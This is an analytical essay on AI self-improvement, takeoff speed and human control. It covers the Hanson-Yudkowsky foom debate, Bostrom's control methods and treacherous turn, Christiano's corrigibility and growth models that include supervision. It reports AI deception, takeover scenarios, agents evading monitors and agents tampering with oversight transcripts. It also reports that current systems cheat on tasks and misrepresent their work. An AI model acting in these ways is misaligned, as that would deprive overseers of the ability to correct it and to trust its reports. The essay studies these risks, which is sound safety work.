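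Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They thought that formal verification, which means proving that software behaves as specified, suits only restricted programs such as train schedulers. A superintelligence, they argued, would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the whole world as its input. Their point about language is weak, because the seL4 operating-system kernel uses the general-purpose language C, and its developers completed a proof in 2009 that it meets its specification, although the proof took some 200,000 lines for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Their point about the world is stronger, because proving that a machine harms nobody would require a formal definition of harm and a reliable model of how people and things respond to the machine, and neither exists.

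### Safeguards inside and outside the code

A step counter is useless if the machine can rewrite it. In their July 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues consider a program that contains a description of its whole code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a successor. They prove that a finite series of rewrites can turn such a program into any other program, and that each version before the last can still continue the process. The rewrites can change any part of the code, including a safety rule and the evaluator meant to protect it. They conclude that an unconditional safeguard must be somewhere the program cannot write, such as separate hardware or a human institution.

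The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it shows which rewrites are possible but not which ones a machine would make. Gandhi could swallow the pill, but he refuses it. Similarly, a machine whose evaluator rejects any change to its safety rule will keep both the rule and the evaluator, as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes. The evaluator can't recognise every good change, but it could reject every change it can't check. The result is a good reason not to rely on a rule just because it is in the code, but it doesn't refute the argument that a machine would choose to keep its goals.

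Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable evaluator and method of search, their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine. Both start with the same code and make the same rewrites in the same order. Schmidhuber's guarantee of optimality therefore applies to their program too, but only relative to the utility function, whatever that function contains.

They describe human oversight as the natural outside boundary, and at present the only one. They recommend giving humans a veto over self-modification and keeping the veto equipment out of the system's reach. Their mathematics supports an outside boundary, but choosing a human one is a policy judgement. The boundary also has to hold against a machine that uses the advice it gives to get round the boundary, as in Good's story of the off switch, or that tampers with the records people need to use a veto well, as the OpenAI agents tried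 to do in July 2026.

Proofs could make such a boundary easier to operate. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a system makes to itself should carry a proof, so that people can establish properties of the system even as it changes. She thinks progress in verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. Because proofs are usually easier to check than to find, a small, fixed checker outside the machine could check proofs that only the machine could find. People would need to understand only the checker and the property it enforces, though they would still have to state that property correctly.

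### Systems trained by gradient descent

Most of these theorems concern machines with explicit utility functions, and several also require a search for proofs. Developers instead train present AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts the billions of numbers in a neural network, called weights, in small steps that improve its performance in training. None of these weights is labelled as a goal, so developers have to infer what the system aims at, if it has a stable aim at all, whereas the designers of a Gödel machine write u themselves.

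The Löbian obstacle therefore doesn't stop present developers or their systems from creating successors. Löb's theorem applies only to those who insist on proof, and they approve a new model because it does well in tests, which give weaker assurance. The results of Everitt and colleagues might apply to a trained system that plans ahead, but nobody chose how such a system values its future. Training might produce any of the three types, or a mixture. If the system never had a chance to rewrite itself during training, it might behave the same way there whichever type it was.

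Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed language models can read and control their own weights. The weights are also far too numerous for a model to take in at once. Some agents rewrite the software around a model but leave the model unchanged. When models revise their own answers without outside feedback, the gains usually stop after a few rounds, and the answers sometimes get worse. So for now, training and the computers that run it are mostly outside the model, as the argument for an external safeguard requires. This protection would weaken if developers let AI systems run their successors' training.

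Several recent systems have "Gödel machine" in their names but use no proofs of improvement. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own code and produce a branching family of versions. Earlier systems favoured the versions with the best scores on programming tests, but Wang and colleagues found that a version's own score can be a poor guide to its potential for further improvement. They propose a measure that takes its descendants into account. This gives a better estimate of which line of agents will become good at programming, but it doesn't measure whether the later versions would still let people correct them.

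## Whether slower growth would leave humans in control, 2008 to 2018

Developers who can't prove that a system is safe have to build it, see what goes wrong and correct the next version. This may work better in a slower takeoff, since developers could make many corrections over thirty years but none in a weekend. Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Christiano disagreed about how fast a takeoff would be and how much its speed matters for human control.

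### Many competitors or one

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving tools. It keeps the best tools for its own developers, who use them to make better ones, and it plans to continue in private until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that tools sometimes improve one another in bursts, but that the bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

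Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If better tools could let a small team outpace everyone else, Engelbart's team was a good candidate, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why this would be different for a small team of AI minds.

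Yudkowsky replied that much depends on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Engelbart's tools helped his staff write and share documents but didn't make them more intelligent, whereas an AI that improves its own design is improving the designer. The difference is real, but it doesn't refute Hanson, because an AI may also need thousands of small insights. To pull ahead, it would have to find them faster than all the other researchers and their AI systems.

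Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. The gap tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. It tends to be small if competitors can copy one another or need one another's products. He noted that early life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival form, but that farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, mainly because information leaked more easily. He thought this was a good sign for the future.

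Hanson had called these conditions "friendliness factors". Yudkowsky objected to the name because a single mind more powerful than all others could still be Friendly, in his sense of the word, if it didn't kill people or order them about. Hanson hoped to avoid domination by having many competitors, while Yudkowsky wanted the dominant machine to have the right goals.

Neither arrangement amounts to human control. A hundred rival AI systems could stop any one from dominating even if people could not direct any of them. People would keep some influence as owners, customers and voters, but only as long as the systems depended on them or obeyed their laws. Separate systems might also cooperate, as the OpenAI agents of July 2026 did even though they were supposed to work alone.

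### Returns on thought

Yudkowsky addressed the question of speed again in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The paper focuses on the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself.

Nobody has measured the returns on greater intelligence in a self-improving AI, so Yudkowsky looked for indirect evidence in human evolution, the history of computing and the progress of chess programs. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses a lot of energy. Natural selection kept enlarging it over several million years, so the benefits of extra brain tissue must have continued to outweigh the drawbacks. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against steeply diminishing returns. But natural selection favors survival and reproduction, so the evidence bears only indirectly on how much a better mind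 contributes to AI research.

He proposed that both sides in such debates write down their curves of investment and return and state which curves they think past observations have ruled out. This would make it harder to explain away every awkward case with a new analogy.

The curves describe ability and have no term for human control. In a short summary of the machine's goals near the start, Yudkowsky took the Humean view that goals are independent of intelligence and accepted Omohundro's argument about resources. On his account, steep returns would make a bad goal more dangerous because people would have less time to discover it. Shallow returns would give them more time but wouldn't improve the goal.

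### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the arguments about growth and control together. He used "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all areas of interest, and described the approach to it with a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so it is high when a lot of good work produces little gain.

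The design effort comes partly from people and partly from the system itself. If H is the human contribution, R is recalcitrance, and the system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, I, the formula becomes, in suitable units:

dI/dt = (H + I) / R

Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system begins to do more of the work than people do. Here it comes when I equals H.

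The crossover doesn't guarantee an explosion, because R may change as well. Once I is much larger than H, a constant R gives exponential growth (p = 1 in the growth equation). If R rises in proportion to I, the system's extra work doesn't speed up its growth, which is linear (p = 0). If R falls in inverse proportion to I, p is 2 and the formula becomes Moravec's equation. The crossover is then the moment at which humans do 50 per cent of the research.

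Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance at the critical time. For example, a system that has just learned to read well could absorb whole libraries, and its owners might already have enough computers to run it much faster. The historical evidence is harder to interpret. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that costs in many industries fall exponentially while production rises exponentially, so rapid progress in computer chips may reflect growing effort more than low recalcitrance. In many fields, returns also diminish as effort accumulates.

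Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He considered a slow takeoff less likely than the other two.

### From the growth curve to control

Bostrom linked the speed of growth to control by comparing the length of the takeoff with the leading project's head start. He was asking when a project would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, four years before the Soviet Union. With the same head start and a takeoff lasting a week, the leader would finish long before its rival began. If the takeoff lasted twenty years, the rival would begin when the leader was only a fifth of the way through. Bostrom thought that a fast takeoff would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage and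 that a slow one would probably leave several projects competing.

The curve also determines how long people have to respond. A slow takeoff would give them time to test new safeguards, train experts and pass laws, but in a fast one they would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand.

Bostrom also needed premises about goals, because a machine with a decisive advantage might follow its owners' instructions. He used the same two as Yudkowsky, one about the independence of goals from intelligence and the other about the pursuit of resources.

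Bostrom called the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence does what its makers want the control problem. He compared it with an employer's problem with an employee whose interests may differ. His methods fall into the same two groups as Chalmers's external and internal constraints. The first four in the table limit the system's capability, and the other four select its motivation.

| Method | What the makers do | Main difficulty |
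|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Restrict its contact with the outside world | The people who talk to it may let it out |
| Incentives | Arrange rewards and penalties so that cooperation pays | People must remain able to enforce them |
| Stunting | Limit its hardware, abilities or information | A system weak enough to be safe may be of little use |
| Tripwires | Monitor it and shut it down at signs of danger | It may learn to avoid the monitors |
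| Direct specification | State the goals or rules it should follow | Nobody can easily state everything that people care about |
| Domesticity | Give it modest goals with few side effects | "Few side effects" is hard to define |
| Indirect normativity | Have it work out what people would want on reflection | People may be unable to check the answer |
| Augmentation | Enhance a mind that already has humane motives | The enhancement may change the motives |

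Vinge had argued against boxing, or confinement. Bostrom regarded all the capability methods as temporary aids, since a growing system would eventually overcome them. Its makers would therefore have to get its motivation right before it was strong enough to resist correction, and the speed of its growth would determine how long they had.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's best-known argument depends much less on the speed of growth. It develops the warning from Yudkowsky and his colleagues that a machine with bad goals might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful. Bostrom called the eventual change in behaviour the "treacherous turn".

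He imagined a future in which self-driving cars and other robots cause accidents for years. Better software keeps reducing the number of accidents, so people conclude that more intelligent systems are safer. When a company then tests a far more capable system in a closed environment, it behaves extremely well, and the warnings of a few critics sound like earlier ones that proved wrong. The company releases the system, which waits until it is strong enough and then takes over.

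This scenario needs a fairly slow takeoff, because the reassuring record takes years to build up. If the system turns against people only when its chance of success exceeds some threshold, it will pass every test before that point. A century-long takeoff allows more such tests than a week-long one, and the people who run them may become more confident without learning anything about the system's goals.

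The system need not deceive anyone at first. Bostrom described an AI, much like Yudkowsky's machine that makes people smile, that pleases its sponsor by being useful until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would produce more happiness. Before then, even a completely honest system couldn't have warned its makers, because it hadn't yet thought of the electrodes.

Systems that plan to deceive people might be caught while they are still bad at it, in which case a slow takeoff would produce a series of clumsy attempts that people could learn from. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that a system able to hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions would expect to be caught and so wouldn't try anything. He argued that the first attempt would come from a system that expected to hide everything. This reply assumes that the weaker system judges its own skill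 correctly, but an overconfident one would give itself away. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 tried to tamper with the transcripts of their activity, and investigators found out. This is evidence that some systems make clumsy attempts, though more skilful ones may have gone unnoticed.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued in 2018 that a slow takeoff was more likely. By "slow" he meant that world output would complete a doubling over four years before it first doubled in a single year. AI Impacts, a research group, generalizes this to say that the economy should have completed a doubling in 4n years or less before it doubles in n years.

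World output normally grows by about 3 per cent a year and takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. If Christiano was right, people would live through at least four years of extraordinary growth before the first one-year doubling began.

His main reason was that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and a worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. If somebody could raise the money to train an AI able to take over the world, somebody else could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that could transform the world but not take it over. He acknowledged nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception.

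The hardest case for Christiano was the difference between chimpanzees and humans, who have similar brains but very different achievements. He answered that evolution had not selected apes for scientific ability, while developers try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky thought this dismissed the best available evidence, because humans show that a modest change in design can produce a huge change in what a mind can do. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

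The word "slow" can mislead. Christiano expected AI to have large effects sooner than his opponents did, because weaker systems would already be changing the world. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* adds that a smooth takeoff may take less calendar time than an abrupt one, since developers use each new system to help build the next. Christiano later said that a very fast takeoff would be likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research and then one day became willing. Keeping AI out of research could therefore preserve human control for a time but make the eventual takeoff harder to control.

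A slow takeoff can also end quickly. If a project's capability doubles in four years, then two, then one, and so on (the case p = 2), it would become infinite after eight years. A project three months ahead of its rival is about 3 per cent more capable at the start, 25 per cent more capable with a year left, and four times as capable with a month left. Even if growth stopped short of infinity, a small head start could become decisive late in a takeoff that Christiano would call slow.

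Economic output may also be a poor measure of danger. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually but have little effect on the economy until near the end. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1 per cent of world output and quadruples every year while the rest stays constant. After about four and a half years, total output is 50 per cent higher, and over the following year it doubles. AI output has grown at the same rate throughout, but the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition because total output did not double over a four-year period before it doubled in a single year.

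### A system that helps people correct it

Christiano also had a reason for optimism that concerned the system's character rather than its speed. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) describes an "act-based" agent, which is guided by its overseer's short-term preferences. Before acting, the agent might predict how pleased the overseer would be with each option. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns itself off because it predicts that the overseer wants this. The agent also has no reason to protect its goals if the overseer wants to be able to change them, so Christiano regarded such agents as exceptions to Omohundro's argument.

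He acknowledged that cooperation would be fragile if an agent had long-term goals of its own and accepted correction only as a way of achieving them. A small difference between its goals and the overseer's could then make the two adversaries.

An act-based agent could begin with only an approximate idea of what its overseer wants. It would know that the overseer wanted this idea to become more accurate, so it would help to improve it. If it built a successor, it would try to build one that followed the overseer's preferences rather than the agent's distorted copy of them. In the argument for goal stability, by contrast, a machine passes its mistakes on to its successors.

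Christiano called the result a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that any system that starts out corrigible enough should become more so. He compared the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine. Developers would have to make the first system corrigible enough, but they wouldn't need to give it perfect values.

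The argument depends on each system being corrigible enough to help with the next, and doesn't require a slow takeoff. But a slow takeoff would help people find out whether systems meet that condition. Christiano thought it would be relatively easy for an AI to predict that people object to being misled, and he expected a great deal of evidence on this long before systems became superhuman. He also thought such predictions would improve as systems became more intelligent.

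### Objections to the basin

A system can predict that people would object without caring that they would. One planning a treacherous turn would predict objections very well and use those predictions to avoid being caught. Christiano's agent is safe because its predictions of approval determine what it does, so his argument depends on whether training produces such an agent. He conceded that learned corrigibility could fail in unfamiliar situations and would not by itself protect against such failures. As a remedy, he proposed adversarial training, in which developers search for situations that make the system misbehave and train it on them.

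Christiano reports Yudkowsky's objection that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then reconsider the underlying principle once it is more intelligent and behave in extreme ways. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a version of corrigibility simple enough for people to formalise and check. Christiano answered that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a principle it thinks about explicitly. He did not claim to have shown this, and said his approach was reasonably likely to solve the problem, "though not knowably".

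Christiano hoped to build more capable systems by "capability amplification", in which many copies of an agent divide a hard task into small parts and act together. Yudkowsky criticised the plan in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI also published. He argued that a system made of aligned parts is not necessarily aligned. Copies that each carry out one step of a learning algorithm may not understand what the algorithm is learning, so none of them could tell whether it was serving a good purpose.

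*The limits of corrigibility* questions whether people can define corrigibility without first working out human values. Obeying an off switch is simple. But an AI might be planning a city that people will live in for a century, where every possible plan would change what the inhabitants want. The overseer's present preferences may not determine which changes she would regard as help and which as manipulation. This problem becomes more important as the AI's decisions become more powerful and their effects last longer.

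Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects to the process of correction itself. His example is a builder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder soon finds and fixes leaks and poor steering. Further lake tests show nothing new, although the ship may still break up in a storm. To make it safe, the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

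Developers would have to guess how an AI will behave after it has helped with many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought at length about what it wants. They can add examples of bad behaviour to its training to make that behaviour disappear, but they may not know whether they have removed the cause or only taught the system to pass the tests. A corrigible AI might report a fault it knew about, but it would also be guessing how it would behave after such changes.

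Gillen thinks that going slowly and testing the system continuously as it changes would do little to help developers avoid the problem. If a system at or above human level discovered that it preferred not to be corrected, it could probably recognise a test and pass it.

He agrees that every fault people find and fix improves the odds, and that listing imagined faults can lead someone to overestimate the danger. His claim that this approach is "near guaranteed to fail" rests partly on his own ideas about how future systems might work, so it deserves less confidence than the ship example. Better methods of inspecting a system's internal workings could also do for AI what strength tests on individual parts do for ships.

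*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to define goals that are corrigible from the start. For each action, the agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without giving anything up, and it chooses based on those predictions. Because the predictions already assume it can block changes, it gains nothing by working to block one. According to the abstract, this can make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. The method addresses the incentive to resist correction, but people would still have to notice that the goal needed correcting.

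### What extra time can do

Slower growth gives people more opportunities to learn from failures. This can keep them in control only if dangerous faults appear while the system is still weak enough to correct, and if developers can find the cause of each fault and stop until they have dealt with it. In Bostrom's treacherous turn and Gillen's ship, the dangerous fault doesn't appear in time. Repeating the same tests for ten more years would add little in those cases, but using that time to develop a better test might help a great deal.

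Competition can prevent people from stopping even when a fault is obvious. Suppose two equal companies are on the eight-year curve, and one halts for three months to investigate a problem. If it halts at the beginning, it falls about 3 per cent behind. If it halts four months before the end, it comes back with a quarter of its rival's capability. So in a slow takeoff a company loses little ground by pausing early, but the faults that most need investigating may not appear until a pause would put it far behind. Hanson expected many competitors, which would make domination by one system less likely but would also require more companies to agree to stop.

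The companies might ask an AI to enforce such an agreement. A reader pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that neither side could trust an enforcer that the other could override, so the enforcer couldn't be corrigible to either side. Someone suggested in reply that it answer to a court. The companies would then have given up control of that AI to keep their agreement, and somebody would still have to design a court that both sides trusted.

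## Economic growth models that leave control out, 2017 to 2026

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about diminishing returns mostly by analogy, but economists have a standard equation for them. In recent years several groups have used it to work out when AI research would speed itself up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to two starting points. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI forecasting, built an early formal model of takeoff based on computing power. The models that followed describe research more carefully than Solomonoff and Moravec did, but like them they measure AI labour by its quantity and do not represent whom it serves.

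### Researchers made of software

The basic equation comes from a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the form that Ord gives, it is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the basic productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ measures how well research can be divided among many workers. Researchers working on the same problems at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so Jones took λ to be at most 1. If λ is 0.75, doubling the workforce raises its output by only 68 per cent. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the workforce stays the same size, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by 29 per cent.

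With a fixed number of human researchers, progress would therefore slow down. AI changes this because better software can supply more researchers. Let C be the computing power that a company devotes to research, and let A be the amount of work that each unit of computing power can do. Then

L = CA

Ord points out that this definition counts only AI labour. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

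If C stays constant, this is the growth equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β.

Many papers instead use r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. After A doubles, the research workforce has to be 2^(1/r) times as large to keep A growing at the same percentage rate. If r is 1.5, that means 59 per cent more researchers. Software that is twice as efficient supplies 100 per cent more, so growth speeds up. If r is 0.8, keeping the same rate takes 138 per cent more researchers, which is more than the software supplies, so growth slows.

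Both r and p are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. But two cases with the same r can differ in how sharply progress accelerates. For example, r is 1.5 when λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, and also when λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2. In the first case p is 1.25, and each doubling takes 84 per cent as long as the last. In the second p is 1.1, and each doubling takes 93 per cent as long.

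Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which is a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, although the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. They assume that systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's.

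### What r might be

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They considered systems that could handle the whole development cycle, including choosing research questions. Full automation in this sense already means that humans no longer control much of the direction of research.

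Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and compared it with the growth of software efficiency in each field. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90 per cent interval is 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would fade.

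Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a design feature that owes a lot to work in computer vision, and a count of papers on language leaves that work out. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency grew about threefold. With two thirds of the weight on computing power, these figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. But this method leaves out researchers outside the company, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r.

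The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on that growth, so r could be lower when computing power stays fixed. However, most estimates of r may be too low because they leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

The separate values of λ and β are even less certain than r. When growth has been steady, the data determine only their ratio. Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, but a λ of 1.40 conflicts with Jones's idea that researchers get in one another's way. If λ were 0.75 and r stayed the same, p would fall from 1.39 to about 1.21, and progress would take two and a half years instead of one and a half to reach ten times today's pace. That extra year would matter to anyone preparing safeguards.

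The equation also may not apply at all. Economists have tested it on economies where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion might multiply research effort a hundredfold in a year. Ho and Whitfill note that, under the equation, unlimited researchers could make unlimited progress almost immediately. Real researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others.

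### The compute objection

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a software explosion doesn't supply more chips. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case in which computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third. If only labour grows, the effective value of r is a third of the original estimate. That reduces 1.2 and 1.9 to 0.4 and 0.63, which are too low to sustain an explosion.

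How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power eventually limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires β to be negative, so that ideas become easier to find as technology improves. In that case human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

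They estimated σ at 2.58, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Researchers' wages rose over this period while computing power became much cheaper. The companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, which suggests that computing power can replace researchers.

But the largest training runs also grew. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, experiments became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

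The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024, and they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, which especially weakens the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, in which OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

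Better software might also relieve the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If an AI doubles the efficiency of training, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size, and both inputs to research grow together. This argument fails if the company uses the saving to train a larger model and its experiments have to grow to match. The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can predict what will work at a large scale. Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, though how far is unclear.

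Even a compute bottleneck may allow a large acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in which σ is about 0.83, so computing power eventually limits progress. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. A safety team that now has a year to respond to an advance would then have about 12 days.

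### Loops through the wider economy

In 2026, Davidson, the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, and the researcher Thomas Houlden extended the analysis to several technologies that improve one another. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that doubling the quality of either software or chips multiplies the pace of its own progress by 2^0.7 and the pace of the other's progress by 2^0.4. Either technology alone would have an exponent of 0.7, so its growth would slow down. But when both double, the pace of each is multiplied by 2^1.1, so they accelerate together.

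The same arithmetic implies a way to slow the process. If governments could hold chip technology fixed, software progress would depend only on its own exponent of 0.7 and would slow down without restrictions on software research.

Cunningham and colleagues build on this approach. Their most detailed model includes software efficiency, AI capabilities, human labour, data, economic output, and computing power for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. In the model, more capable AI earns more money to spend on chips and data, which make AI more capable. They ask whether AI could accelerate its own progress without any growth in inputs from outside this loop.

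They also try to measure how close the loop is to sustaining itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. Making training 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. By their calculation, each point must then raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, and rising. Both numbers are rough, partly because the second relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

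People might cross such a threshold without noticing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same feedback and finds that it can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress can also occur without self-amplification. For example, if p = 1.1 and capability first doubles in 12 months, it quadruples after about 23 months, but its percentage growth rate is then only 15 per cent higher than at the start. Present measures of capability are too noisy for anyone to be confident that a change of that size is real. A company that planned to add safeguards once it saw an acceleration would probably add them late.

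Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities might accelerate without broad ones, because a computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm is faster. It is much harder to check whether a successor can be trusted, so AI systems might become far quicker at building successors without becoming much better at supervising them. Cunningham and colleagues drew the distinction to study economic growth, not supervision.

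In their account, people can affect the process by restricting it. They distinguish AI's ability to do research from the actual replacement of human researchers, which regulation might delay, and they expect that political and regulatory constraints could slow deployment substantially. Such constraints slow growth regardless of what the AI systems are trying to do.

*GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives people much more power. It simulates an economy that invests in chips and research, automates more and more tasks, and reinvests the proceeds. A benevolent planner chooses how much to save and invest so as to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Epoch AI used a planner, a common device in economics, to avoid guessing how the markets for AI would work. This also means that someone with good intentions directs the whole economy and that the machines carry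 out every decision.

The planner's possible mistakes are also limited. In one optional setting, the planner is uncertain how much computing power it will take to automate work, and learns as the economy develops. In another, the planner overlooks some of the benefits that research brings to society and invests too little in AI. A society that feared losing control might show the same low investment, but its caution would count as an error in this setting.

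### Labour that does what its owners want

All these models count an hour of AI labour as research by definition. In practice, a company has to get that research out of the systems it runs. If OpenAI had 20 million AI researchers and, say, 5,000 human ones, each human would be responsible for 4,000 AIs. Over an eight-hour day, each human would have an average of about seven seconds to review each AI's work for that day.

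The company could have AI systems do most of the checking, but labour spent on checking is not available for research. To include this, let u be the share of AI labour that goes into the research its owners want. The amount of useful labour is then

L = uCA

and the growth equation becomes

dA/dt = δ(uC)^λ A^(1+λ−β)

For example, if λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.5 and p is 1.25. If the company always spends half its AI labour on supervision, u is 0.5 and progress runs at 0.5^0.75, or about 59 per cent, of its former pace. But p doesn't change, so progress still accelerates.

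The result changes if supervision becomes harder as the systems improve. Suppose u starts at 1 and shrinks in proportion to A^(−1/3). Useful labour then grows only as A^(2/3), and p falls to exactly 1. The table compares the three cases, assuming the first doubling takes 12 months when all the labour is useful.

| Share of labour that is useful | p | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to reach about 1,000 times the starting level |
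|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.25 | 12 months | 2.5 months | 62 months |
| Always half | 1.25 | 20 months | 4.2 months | 104 months |
| All at first, then shrinking as A^(−1/3) | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |

In the last case, only a tenth of the labour is still useful by the end, but growth remains exponential because total labour has risen a thousandfold.

The estimates of r show how much supervision is possible before progress stops accelerating. If u shrinks as A^(−s), the acceleration ends when s reaches 1 − 1/r. For r = 1.2, this happens if the useful share falls to about 31 per cent by the time A has risen a thousandfold. For r = 1.9, the share would have to fall below 4 per cent. Because r is uncertain, it is also uncertain how much supervision a company could maintain while its progress kept accelerating.

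Supervision can speed up progress overall. Chan and colleagues report that current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks, disobey instructions and misrepresent their work. If 60 per cent of the work of unsupervised systems were worthless, a company that used half its AI labour for checking, and could then rely on the other half, would progress faster than one that checked nothing.

The share u can also fall because the systems pursue aims of their own. The equation gives the same result whether a company assigns half its machines to supervision or half of them ignore their instructions.

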